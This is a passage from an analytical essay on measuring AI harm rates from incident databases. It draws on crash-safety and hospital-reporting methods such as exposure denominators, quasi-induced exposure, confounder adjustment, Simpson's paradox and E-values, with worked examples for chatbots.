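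Selective records also limit learning, because developers don't need a representative sample of failures but can't learn from a kind of failure that is never recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and assigns each a main failure. It warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

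### What incident reports measured in English hospitals

Hospitals offer a good test of whether voluntary reports can measure safety, because hospitals know their exposure. Staff in England's National Health Service have reported patient safety incidents to a national system since 2003. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) collected 5.9 million of these reports. They divided the number of reports from each hospital trust in 2011 by its admissions that year and compared this rate with other measures of quality.

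Trusts' reporting rates had practically no correlation (−0.01) with their death rates relative to what was expected for the patients they treated. If the reports measured danger, trusts that reported more should have had more deaths than expected. Reporting rates also had no significant correlation with the share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month (0.09). They were higher where staff said the trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where staff said it punished the people involved in incidents (−0.18).

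These correlations are small, so reporting culture explains only a little of the difference between trusts. Deaths are also a crude measure of safety, since most incidents don't kill anyone. Reports of deaths did rise slightly with actual mortality (0.16), which may mean that staff report the worst harms more consistently than minor ones. Even so, the result suggests that a measure of exposure would not be enough to turn AI incident counts into harm rates. The hospitals had such a measure, and Howell and colleagues still concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

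The reports were probably also far from complete. According to *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data*, reviews of patients' notes in various countries have found that 4 to 16 per cent of people admitted to hospital suffer an adverse event. Howell and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 reports of harm per 100 admissions at a typical trust.

*Learning without Borders*, a study of error reporting at the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, says that incident systems can't produce rates because they lack firm definitions, reliable figures for the population at risk and systematic surveillance. The standard way to measure error rates in medicine is to review patients' charts for errors, whether or not anyone reported them. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to review a sample of its conversations, which requires the company's logs.

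Uneven reporting may also explain why Abraham and colleagues found such a weak match between the AI Incident Database and California's collision reports, though the small number of incidents may have contributed. The database had just 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57 per cent of the months, so it would have been a poor guide to monthly changes even if the press had chosen its stories at random.

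### The reply: people already use the counts

Many supporters of harm rates accept these criticisms, and some helped make them. McGregor co-wrote both the framework by Mengesha and colleagues and the public-health study by Abraham and colleagues. He also co-wrote the database's editorial guide with Atherton, in which they warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of the biases in coverage.

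Supporters reply that someone has to decide which harms to tackle first, and a list of possible failures doesn't rank them. Without rates, officials and journalists will use the raw counts. McGregor calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", although the editorial guide says it isn't a census. The guide also explains that a company can have a high count because it sells many products or because editors reviewed old records. Merging two entries for the same company can raise its total without any new incident.

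Mengesha and colleagues found plenty of demand for a better method. Of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals who answered their questionnaire, 80 per cent said they would use the method and 95 per cent said they would use other people's results if the method was sound. These figures probably overstate the demand, since 29 of the 44 had already taken part in the team's interviews. But there was demand in health care too. When Howell and colleagues did their study, England's care regulator was using reporting rates to assess hospitals, and a major inquiry into failings at one hospital had expressed disbelief that such comparisons weren't already routine.

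The reply is a good argument for correcting raw counts, but it doesn't show that a corrected figure will be accurate. The English regulator's figures accounted for admissions and were still misleading. A rate also looks more scientific than a count, so people may trust a bad rate more than a bad count. An agency would also need the individual cases, because Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method won't identify new ways AI causes harm.

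Supporters and critics disagree on three points. The first is whether anyone can measure how much people use AI systems. Supporters often accept an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two, while critics doubt that conversations or tasks can measure exposure as miles do for cars. The second is whether analysts can make different uses comparable, when a teenager's late-night confession and an engineer's request for code may each count as one conversation. The third is whether reporting is consistent enough across years and companies, or whether analysts can correct for the differences.

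## Can the use of AI systems be counted as miles are?

Every car has an odometer that counts its miles. A mile is the same for a robotaxi as for an old hatchback, so one unit works for all cars and all kinds of crash. Crash risk also rises roughly in line with distance, because a car that goes twice as far passes about twice as many junctions, cyclists and other cars.

Miles are only roughly equal in risk. In the IIHS study, human drivers crashed about twice as often per mile in Phoenix as in San Francisco. An analyst can correct for a difference of that size, but the risk in chatbot conversations varies far more. Someone asking for a recipe has almost no risk of being encouraged to self-harm, while someone in a suicidal crisis may have a high risk. A rate of self-harm per conversation would therefore depend mostly on the share of conversations that are low-risk, such as requests for recipes.

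Mengesha and colleagues avoid this by counting only conversations about suicide or self-harm. But each harm then needs its own unit. An analyst studying invented court citations would have to count legal queries, and one studying voice-cloning scams would have to count phone calls. Even the narrower unit is uneven, because conversations vary in length. In the widely reported suicides, people had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and a conversation that long can count the same as one with a single question.

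### What a hospital could divide by

Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in health care. The smallest is the model output, which is any prediction, risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter, which counts if any AI system was active during it.

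Suppose two hospitals use AI to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the software's errors harm 40 patients a year at each hospital. Hospital A's software recalculates each patient's risk much more often than hospital B's.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 40 | 40 |
| Model outputs | 8 million | 2 million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
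| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 5 | 20 |
| Harms per 100,000 decisions | 40 | 40 |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 20 | 10 |

Hospital B is four times as dangerous as hospital A per output, equally dangerous per decision, and half as dangerous per encounter.

Outputs are the worst of the three, because the software's maker controls how many there are. If the software recalculates twice as often, the harm rate per output halves even though patients are no safer. A robotaxi company could also pad its mileage with empty trips, but every extra mile is another chance to crash. Santoro adds that one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and that current hospital systems can't trace which of them contributed to a bad result.

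Decisions are a more relevant unit because they are where AI changes a patient's care. Hospitals could count them if electronic health records flagged them, but most records don't. Counting decisions also misses some failures. If the software fails to warn about a patient with sepsis, it makes no recommendation, so there is no decision to count. An update that removed half the false alarms would also reduce the number of decisions and so raise the harm rate per decision.

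Encounters are the easiest unit to estimate from existing data. Santoro calls them the bluntest unit, because a visit in which the AI did something trivial counts as much as one in which it drove the main judgement. They are still probably the closest equivalent to a mile, because the software's design barely affects their number and they include patients the software missed.

None of the three shows that the AI caused the harm. To establish that, Santoro says, a hospital would need to compare patients treated with the AI to patients treated without it.

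### Uses that nobody counts

Nearly all large employers use hiring software, but nobody knows how often. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report which estimated that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, and that more than 90 per cent of employers with such systems rely on them for first-cut decisions. To count that use, an analyst would need the number of applicants whose chances the software affected, which employers don't have to disclose, vendors don't report and no regulator collects.

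The number of adopters is a poor substitute for a count of uses, as police use of facial recognition shows. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often it leads to wrongful arrests. They found that seven US federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of the searching, and nobody adds up their searches. So they estimated the share of jurisdictions that use the technology, at 25 per cent in 2023 and 27 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial product doubled, and a denominator based on adopters would have missed nearly all of that growth.

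These gaps are fixable in principle, because the software could log each use and a law could require companies to publish the totals. Deliberate misuse is harder to count because, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". Two of their worked examples were unclassifiable largely for this reason.

One study examined how many large financial firms suffer a data breach when attacked with the help of AI. The exposure is the number of attacks, including those that failed. The best available source was Verizon's yearly collection of security incidents, in which 87 per cent of the incidents at large financial firms were breaches in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. These figures almost certainly overstate how often attacks succeed, probably because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and outsiders never hear of them.

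The trend in harm was unclear too. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the fall may be noise. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

In the other example, deepfake investment scams, the answer depends on the choice of denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If exposure is the number of Americans online, which has hardly changed, the harm rate also rose by about half. But deepfake fraud attempts on call centres rose by 1,300 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to one industry figure. If attempted investment scams had grown as fast, the harm rate per attempt would have fallen by almost 90 per cent. Mengesha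 and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, but they had no count of attempts to support a classification.

### How missing miles produced a 40 per cent improvement

Exposure is a weak point for cars too. Waymo is the only driverless operator with a well-founded crash rate, but even its mileage has to be partly estimated. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, had to interpolate between Waymo's published totals to get the 116 million miles that matched the crash filings.

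Estimating mileage for the rest of the industry requires more guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues estimated all driverless mileage in 2025 by dividing Waymo's total by its share of the industry. For that share, they averaged Waymo's 49 per cent of reported miles and its 68 per cent of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4 incidents per million miles with only the first figure and about 7 with only the second. Using the share of crashes as a share of miles is also circular, because it assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as everyone else.

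A more serious error involved Tesla. In May 2016 a Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida, killing the driver. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated and found no defect. Its *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the case, also reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had dropped by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the figure attracted broad attention as an apparent validation of Autopilot by the federal regulator.

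NHTSA didn't publish the crash and mileage totals behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical firm in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017, sued when it got no answer, and received them in November 2018. It published the results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage at installation. Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after it. In 5,714 cars the two readings were the same, so the mileage at installation is known. In most of the others, the readings differed or the earlier one was missing, and NHTSA counted the unknown miles as zero.

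| Odometer readings | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

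The bottom row gives 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a drop of 39 per cent. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes happened in cars with no recorded miles before Autosteer. Without those crashes, the drop is only 22 per cent. NHTSA also left out about 59 million miles that the cars with a gap drove between their two readings. If half of those miles came before installation and half after, both rates are 0.72. The even split is only a guess, but it shows how much the reported drop depends on the omitted miles.

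In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true change could be anything from a rise of about 4 per cent to more than a doubling, so this doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. also doubted the data, because in its regression a car became less likely to crash the further it had driven, possibly because crashed cars spend time off the road for repairs. The data also left out cars scrapped before Autosteer came out.

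In a mailing-list post, *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, the engineer Peter Bishop (2019) reworked the figures with estimates for some of the missing miles and found little or no difference between before and after. Insurance data suggested a modest benefit at most. Cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 per cent fewer collision claims, but other types of claim showed no significant change. NHTSA called its own calculation "cursory" in 2018 and said in 2019 that it was reviewing the reanalysis.

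All this happened even though the regulator could demand data, the manufacturer could read its cars' odometers remotely, and everyone agreed on the unit. AI companies' logs could easily have the same fault. For example, if a company starts logging the use of a feature some months after launch, it will have no usage data to compare with the harms from those first months.

### Methods that need no mileage

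Crash researchers have long lacked good mileage data and have developed methods that don't need it. One is *double pair comparison*, which uses what happened to another person in the same car to gauge how violent the crash was.

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, used it to find out whether women are more likely than men to die in the same crash. They needed four counts: female drivers killed (A), passengers killed beside female drivers (B), male drivers killed (C) and passengers killed beside male drivers (D). The relative risk is then:

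R = (A / B) / (C / D)

For example, one comparison used belted drivers aged about 25 with a male front passenger aged 25 to 34. With a woman driving, 59 drivers and 53 passengers died, a ratio of 1.11. With a man driving, 103 drivers and 110 passengers died, a ratio of 0.94. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives R, which is 1.19 here, so the women's risk was 19 per cent higher than the men's. With other groups of passengers, R ranged from 0.38 to 1.95 because some of the counts were tiny. Averaged over all front-seat occupants of that age in crashes from 2010 to 2020, the women's risk was 12 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 21.

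The key assumption is that a passenger's chance of dying in a given crash doesn't depend on who is driving. If that holds, more violent crashes raise driver and passenger deaths together, and the effect cancels out. The calculation uses neither miles nor harmless crashes, so it works with data on fatal crashes alone. This makes it interesting for AI, because the public databases contain only harms and near harms. But it measures the risk of dying once a crash has happened, not how often people crash.

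*Quasi-induced exposure* does address who causes crashes. In a collision between two cars where only one driver was at fault, the other driver was simply in the way. If at-fault drivers hit people more or less at random, the drivers they hit are a sample of everyone on the road. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* gives the usual formula:

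involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers / group's share of not-at-fault drivers

If teenagers are 12 per cent of the drivers at fault and 6 per cent of those not at fault, their ratio is 2, which means that they cause twice as many of these crashes as the average driver for the amount they drive.

The method can measure driving that no survey would capture well. Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, examined 90,467 two-vehicle crashes in which the driver not at fault was 16 or 17. Of these drivers, 1.2 per cent of the 16-year-olds and 1.7 per cent of the 17-year-olds had never held a licence, which suggests that unlicensed teenagers do very little of the driving at those ages. To test the assumption that chance selects the drivers not at fault, they compared these drivers with those in three-vehicle crashes, whose selection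 should be even more random. The two groups were similar, with women making up 52 per cent of both, though Black drivers were 15 per cent of the first and 12 per cent of the second.

The method doesn't always match more conventional designs. In *Limits of the quasi induced exposure method*, Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues compared it with a standard case-control study, using data on 10,748 French drivers involved in fatal crashes. They found with both approaches that alcohol and cannabis raise the risk of causing a fatal crash, but concluded that the two aren't equivalent, mainly because they select different drivers.

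### Driverless cars without their mileage

Jang applied quasi-induced exposure to rear-end crashes, in which one car strikes another. Human drivers as a whole strike as often as they are struck, so their ratio of striking to being struck is 1.000. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without the largest operator, the ratio was still 0.143, but the interval widened to 0 to 0.45.

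This assumes that a car gets struck in proportion to how much it drives. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often and the ratio will make them look better than they are. Jang replies that driverless cars were standing still in 52 per cent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, so there is no sign of this bias. That isn't very convincing, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

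Waymo's mileage data allow a better test of the assumption. In the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind about 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the interval just included no difference. If that figure is right, the assumption is wrong in the opposite direction, and Jang's ratio overstates how often driverless cars run into others. But this test requires mileage data, which the method is meant to do without.

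Waymo's mileage also allows a partial check on Jang's finding that single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up unusually small shares of crashes. A crash type's share falls when its rate falls by more than the overall crash rate. Waymo's single-vehicle crashes per mile were 0.15 times the human rate and its crashes overall were 0.32 times, so its single-vehicle share should be about 0.47 times the human share. That figure is within Jang's range for all operators, 0.19 to 0.56.

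The single-vehicle finding is more secure than the one about turning crashes. The language model that Jang used to classify crashes tended to put too many in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its errors makes the driverless share even smaller. For turning crashes, the federal data have no field for checking the model's classifications. When Jang counted every collision that involved a left turn or a U-turn, the driverless share was still below the human share in the simpler comparisons. But it was 1.24 times the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

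### Would this work for AI?

An AI version would compare a harm that the system might have caused with one that it couldn't have affected. Suppose two clinics use different AI scribes and log mistakes in patients' records, but neither knows how many appointments its scribe transcribed. Clinic A's log has 30 false statements in the scribe's notes and 60 wrong weights, which a nurse enters before the appointment. Clinic B's log has 20 of each. If the nurses are equally careful, clinic A had about three times as many appointments, because it had three times as many wrong weights. Clinic A's scribe made 0.5 false statements for each wrong weight and clinic B's made 1.0, so clinic B's scribe makes about twice as many false statements per appointment, even though its log has fewer of them.

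The comparison fails if the nurses at one clinic are more careful or have scales that enter the weight automatically. It also fails if the scribe affects the control. A doctor who no longer has to type may have time to spot and correct a wrong weight, which would lower the number of wrong weights and make the scribe look worse.

A control harm is hard to find for a general-purpose chatbot. Billing complaints rise with the number of customers, but they leave out people on free accounts, who may include many of the teenagers an analyst is most worried about. A chatbot that people use for everything can also affect almost any other harm in their lives. Incident databases also wouldn't contain a control harm such as billing errors, because newspapers don't report them.

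Quasi-induced exposure works because a careless driver hits whoever happens to be there. Chatbots have no equivalent of the driver who is hit by chance. A person in a harmful conversation with a chatbot chose to start it, often because of the same distress that made it dangerous. The method is therefore most likely to work for narrow systems that operate alongside people who make ordinary mistakes, such as AI scribes, and least likely for companion chatbots.

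### What AI companies disclose about use

For chatbots, exposure data has to come mainly from the companies. Published totals show that ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold in two years, to roughly 850 million in December 2025. They don't show how much each person used it, since someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who talks to it for hours.

Figures on risky conversations are much rarer. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 850 million users, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. If its detection method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no such signs, these errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent.

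It is also a single estimate, which Mengesha and colleagues had to use for every month of 2024 and 2025. Their exposure figure could therefore grow only as fast as the number of users. As of May 2026, Google had not published an equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

On misuse, Anthropic's safeguards team gave Verizon data on 793 "threat actors" who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. This number can't serve as a measure of attempted attacks, because it includes only the attackers Anthropic caught and would also rise if Anthropic got better at catching them.

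Surveys don't depend on the companies, but they measure something broader. In October 2025, 35 per cent of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support, more than 200 times OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. The two figures cover different people, but most of the difference must come from the definition, since far more people ask for support than show explicit signs of planning suicide. Dividing the same number of deaths by the size of each group would give harm rates more than a hundredfold apart.

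## Can differences between users and tasks be adjusted for?

Two chatbots can have the same number of conversations, but with very different people about very different things. An analyst comparing their harm rates therefore has to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of its users and their tasks. Crash researchers have tried for decades to separate the effect of the car from the effect of the driver, and they have only partly succeeded, even with much better records than anyone has for AI.

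### Do lighter cars kill more people?

Lighter cars use less fuel, but regulators have long worried that they may also lead to more deaths. NHTSA has repeatedly used logistic regression to estimate how deaths per mile change when a car is 100 pounds lighter but no smaller. It counts everyone who dies in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its regressions adjust for more factors than the six in the Monash ratings, including whether the crash happened at night or on a rural road and which safety equipment the car had.

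*Relationships Between Fatality Risk, Mass, and Footprint in Model Year 2000-2007* (Kahane, 2012) estimated that making a car of below-average weight 100 pounds lighter raised deaths per mile by 1.56 per cent, a statistically significant increase. NHTSA's *Relationships between Fatality Risk, Mass, and Footprint in Model Year 2003-2010* (2016) estimated the increase at 1.49 per cent, and a 2018 update estimated it at 1.20 per cent. Neither of these later estimates was statistically significant.

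Wenzel (2018), in *Assessment of NHTSA’s Report “Relationships Between Fatality Risk, Mass, and Footprint”*, reproduced the 2018 result and tried 31 variations, changing the data, the measure of risk or the factors in the regression. For lighter cars, the estimated rise in deaths ranged from 0.26 to 2.34 per cent. For heavier cars, the estimates ranged from a 0.21 per cent fall in deaths to a 3.10 per cent rise. These estimates are all within NHTSA's margin of error, so they don't contradict each other, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

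The effect is hard to detect partly because it is much smaller than the effects of other factors. In the same regressions, driving at night, on rural roads or on fast roads more than doubles the risk of death. The adjustment for these factors has to be almost perfect to detect an effect of 1 per cent.

Another part is the drivers. In a separate study, Wenzel (2018), in *An Analysis of the Relationship between Casualty Risk Per Crash and Vehicle Mass*, found that lighter cars crash more often per mile. This was unexpected, because a lighter car should stop sooner and swerve more easily. Perhaps worse drivers buy lighter cars, so he added what he could find out about the owners and their cars. These are the results for cars of above-average weight:

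| Added to the regression | Change in crashes per mile for 100 pounds less |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33% more |
| Purchase price | 0.82% more |
| Typical household income of owners | 1.66% more |
| "Bad driver" rating of the car model | 2.56% more |
| Driver's alcohol or drug use | 2.34% more |
| Driver's seat belt use | 2.40% more |
| Make of car | 3.84% more |
| All of these | 3.23% more |

Adjusting for the "bad driver" rating, which draws on factors such as drunk driving, invalid licences and recent traffic offences, barely changed the result. Adjusting for price alone removed about two-thirds of the effect, while adjusting for the make of car increased it by about the same amount. A researcher with only one of these two variables could not have known that the other would move the estimate in the opposite direction.

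The regression also found that cars with side airbags that protect the chest had 7 per cent fewer crashes per mile. An airbag can't prevent a crash, so Wenzel suggests that people who choose such cars may drive more carefully. Epidemiologists deliberately test for effects that should be impossible, and call these tests *negative controls*. If an adjusted model finds such an effect, some confounding remains.

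Kahane suggested that the odd results might come from ignoring how severe the crashes were. Wenzel (2016), in *Effect of Accounting for Crash Severity on the Relationship between Mass Reduction*, therefore left out minor crashes, but most of the odd results remained. The remaining possible explanations were subtle differences between vehicles or drivers, or biases in the police data.

As Wenzel says, these regressions in effect compare a 2,600-pound Dodge Neon with a 2,500-pound Honda Civic and try to account for every other difference between the two. They don't measure the effect of taking 100 pounds out of the Neon, and a comparison of two chatbots has the same problem.

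### Autopilot with the freeways taken out

Adjustment can help much more when one confounder is large and has been measured. Tesla used to publish quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, with and without Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the figures from July 2018 to March 2021. Cars on Autopilot crashed 43 per cent less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

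But people mostly use Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Tesla didn't publish mileage by type of road, so Goodall took it from a study of 28 cars, nearly all of them Teslas. Roads with limits of 55 mph or more made up 93 per cent of the Autopilot miles and only 30 per cent of the others. For the difference in risk he used a study that had recorded about 3,500 ordinary US drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it. In that study 28 per cent of miles were on freeways, and he used this as the standard mix:

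adjusted rate = raw rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (F + (1 − F) × 2.01)

F is the freeway share of the miles driven. The fraction is about 1.6 for Autopilot and almost exactly 1 for manual driving. Averaged over the eleven quarters, the rates were:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% lower |
| Adjusted for type of road | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |

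Type of road therefore explains most of Autopilot's advantage. Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners include very few young drivers, who crash the most. He had only one set of ages for all Tesla owners, so the adjustment raised both crash rates by about 11 per cent. This changes how Teslas compare with other cars, but not how Autopilot compares with manual driving.

The remaining 10 per cent is fragile. If leaving the freeway raised the risk 2.33 times instead of 2.01, it would disappear. The ratio depends on which crashes count, and Tesla's definition (an airbag or other active restraint deployed) didn't exactly match any category in the study of ordinary drivers. Putting that study's other categories through the same formula gives very different answers:

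| Crashes used to compare roads | Risk off the freeway compared with on it | Autopilot after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 times | 47% lower |
| Severe | 1.83 times | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 times | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.38 times | 30% higher |

The airbag row seems closest to Tesla's definition, but it is based on only nine or ten crashes, so Goodall's choice is reasonable. Still, the rows differ enough that someone could pick one to defend Autopilot or another to attack it.

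Even on the same freeway, miles driven with Autopilot still differ from miles driven without it, because drivers often switch it off to change lanes or take an exit, which are riskier. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, which only partly corrects for this. People probably divide work with AI tools in a similar way, handing over the easy parts and keeping the hard ones. That would make the tools look safer than they are.

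### What the driver, the road and the weather correspond to

The confounders in crash research have fairly close equivalents in AI use.

| For cars | For AI | Example of a misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | The user's age, skill and vulnerability | One chatbot is popular with teenagers, the other with accountants |
| The road | The task and its stakes | One system drafts party invitations, the other checks drug doses |
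| Speed limits and crash barriers | The deployer's safeguards | One hospital has a doctor approve every note, the other doesn't |
| The weather and the year | The period | One system's figures include a week of news about a celebrity suicide |

A police officer can see roughly how old a driver is and what the speed limit was. A chatbot user's vulnerability is much harder to record, because the company may know only what the person writes, and a user in crisis who doesn't mention it looks like any other user.

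Safeguards pose a different problem, because it isn't obvious that anyone should adjust for them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm

The middle part depends on whether the deployer has a person approve the output, whether anyone can override it, and how quickly someone notices a failure. If the same model fails once in 1,000 decisions at two banks, and staff catch 80 per cent of the failures at one and none at the other, the first bank's harm rate will be a fifth of the second's. An analyst comparing models should adjust for this difference, but a customer choosing a bank should not, because the staff are part of what the customer is choosing.

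The adjusted estimates can also be biased, because deployers don't choose their safeguards at random. Srivastava and Sah note that companies may test a system harder before letting it run unsupervised, which would make full automation look less dangerous than it is. Highly automated systems may also handle more decisions, and therefore more unusual cases, which would make full automation look more dangerous than it is.

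### The safer system can have the higher harm rate

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each have a million conversations. Most are routine and some are with people in distress.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conversations | 900,000 | 950,000 |
| Harms in them | 9 (1 per 100,000) | 19 (2 per 100,000) |
| Distress conversations | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Harms in them | 50 (50 per 100,000) | 30 (60 per 100,000) |
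| All harms | 59 (5.9 per 100,000) | 49 (4.9 per 100,000) |

A has the higher harm rate overall, although it is safer than B in both kinds of conversation. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, and it happens because A has twice as many conversations with people in distress, who are at much greater risk with either system.

To compare the two fairly, the analyst gives both the same mix of conversations, as Goodall did with roads. In the two systems together, 92.5 per cent of conversations are routine and 7.5 per cent involve distress:

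A: 0.925 × 1 + 0.075 × 50 = 4.7 per 100,000

B: 0.925 × 2 + 0.075 × 60 = 6.4 per 100,000

Adjustment lowers the ratio of A to B from 1.20 to 0.74. The adjusted ratio depends on who uses the systems and for what. It would be 0.5 for a company whose staff only ask routine questions, and 0.83 for a crisis charity. With only 108 harms in total, the 95 per cent interval for the 0.74 figure runs from about 0.50 to 1.08, so B could still be the safer system.

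All this assumes that distress is labelled correctly in the logs. If a detector missed half of the distress conversations in each system, and these were counted as routine, the standardised ratio would be 0.95. Most of A's advantage would disappear, even though the miss rate was the same for both systems and there were no false positives. This is residual confounding from a badly measured factor, and it is likely to be common with chatbots, because people's state of mind has to be inferred by software from their messages.

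Real crash data contain a similar reversal. Wenzel shows that crashes in Alabama are roughly 25 per cent more likely to kill or seriously injure someone than crashes in Florida. After adjustment they are 24 to 41 per cent less likely to, depending on the type of vehicle, because over half of Alabama's recorded crashes are on rural roads, compared with 15 per cent of Florida's. (Florida also leaves many harmless crashes out of its records, which probably exaggerates the adjusted gap.)

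### When adjusting for more makes the estimate worse

Including every logged factor in the regression is a mistake if the system itself affects one of them.

Conversation length is the clearest case. Imagine that two chatbots each talk to 10,000 equally distressed people. With either chatbot, 1 per cent of people come to harm after a short conversation and 5 per cent after a long one. The first chatbot keeps asking questions, so half of its conversations are long. The second refers people to a helpline, and only a tenth of its conversations are long. The first harms 300 people and the second 140. Adjusting for length removes this difference, because conversations of the same length are equally dangerous with either chatbot. The adjustment therefore hides the extra harm that the first chatbot caused by prolonging conversations.

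Adjusting car ratings for impact speed would similarly leave out the benefit of the slower impacts that good automatic brakes produce.

Users' skill can be another such factor. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, the share of patients in whom they found such growths when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the AI did erode the doctors' skill, adjusting for skill measured after its introduction would remove part of the harm from the estimate.

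The usual rule is to adjust only for things that were fixed before the system could affect them, such as the user's age or the first message of the conversation. Conversation length doesn't qualify because it depends partly on the chatbot, but it also depends partly on how desperate the person was at the start. An analyst who doesn't adjust for length avoids removing part of the chatbot's effect from the estimate, but may lose the best available evidence of the person's initial state.

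### When distress leads people to the chatbot

If people who use a companion chatbot harm themselves more often than people who don't, the chatbot may be the cause, or people who were already distressed may have sought it out because it is free, private and available at any hour. In the second case, called *reverse selection*, the risk of harm leads to the use.

Differences between users and non-users can produce a large gap in their rates of harm even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of 100,000 are severely distressed, and that 40 per cent of them use the chatbot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that over a year 2 per cent of the distressed and 0.1 per cent of the others harm themselves, whether or not they use it. Then 89 of the 13,000 users harm themselves, or 0.68 per cent, compared with 201 of the 87,000 non-users, or 0.23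 per cent. The users' rate is about three times as high because a larger share of them are severely distressed.

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that measures chatbot use and mental health on the same day. Measuring people's mental health before they start using a chatbot helps, but distress can change within days, so a questionnaire from six months earlier may miss the crisis that led someone to open the app. Reverse selection also distorts comparisons between chatbots if one has a reputation as a good listener.

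### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Since nobody can measure everything, Srivastava and Sah point researchers who use incident databases to sensitivity analysis, which asks how much an unmeasured confounder could change a result. A common tool for this is the *E-value*. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If one system's users are harmed twice as often as another's after adjustment, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden confounder could explain the whole difference if, after accounting for the factors already in the regression, it was 3.41 times as common among the first system's users and multiplied the risk of harm by 3.41. If either its effect on risk or the difference in how common it is were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For a ratio below 1, the analyst calculates the E-value from the ratio's inverse.

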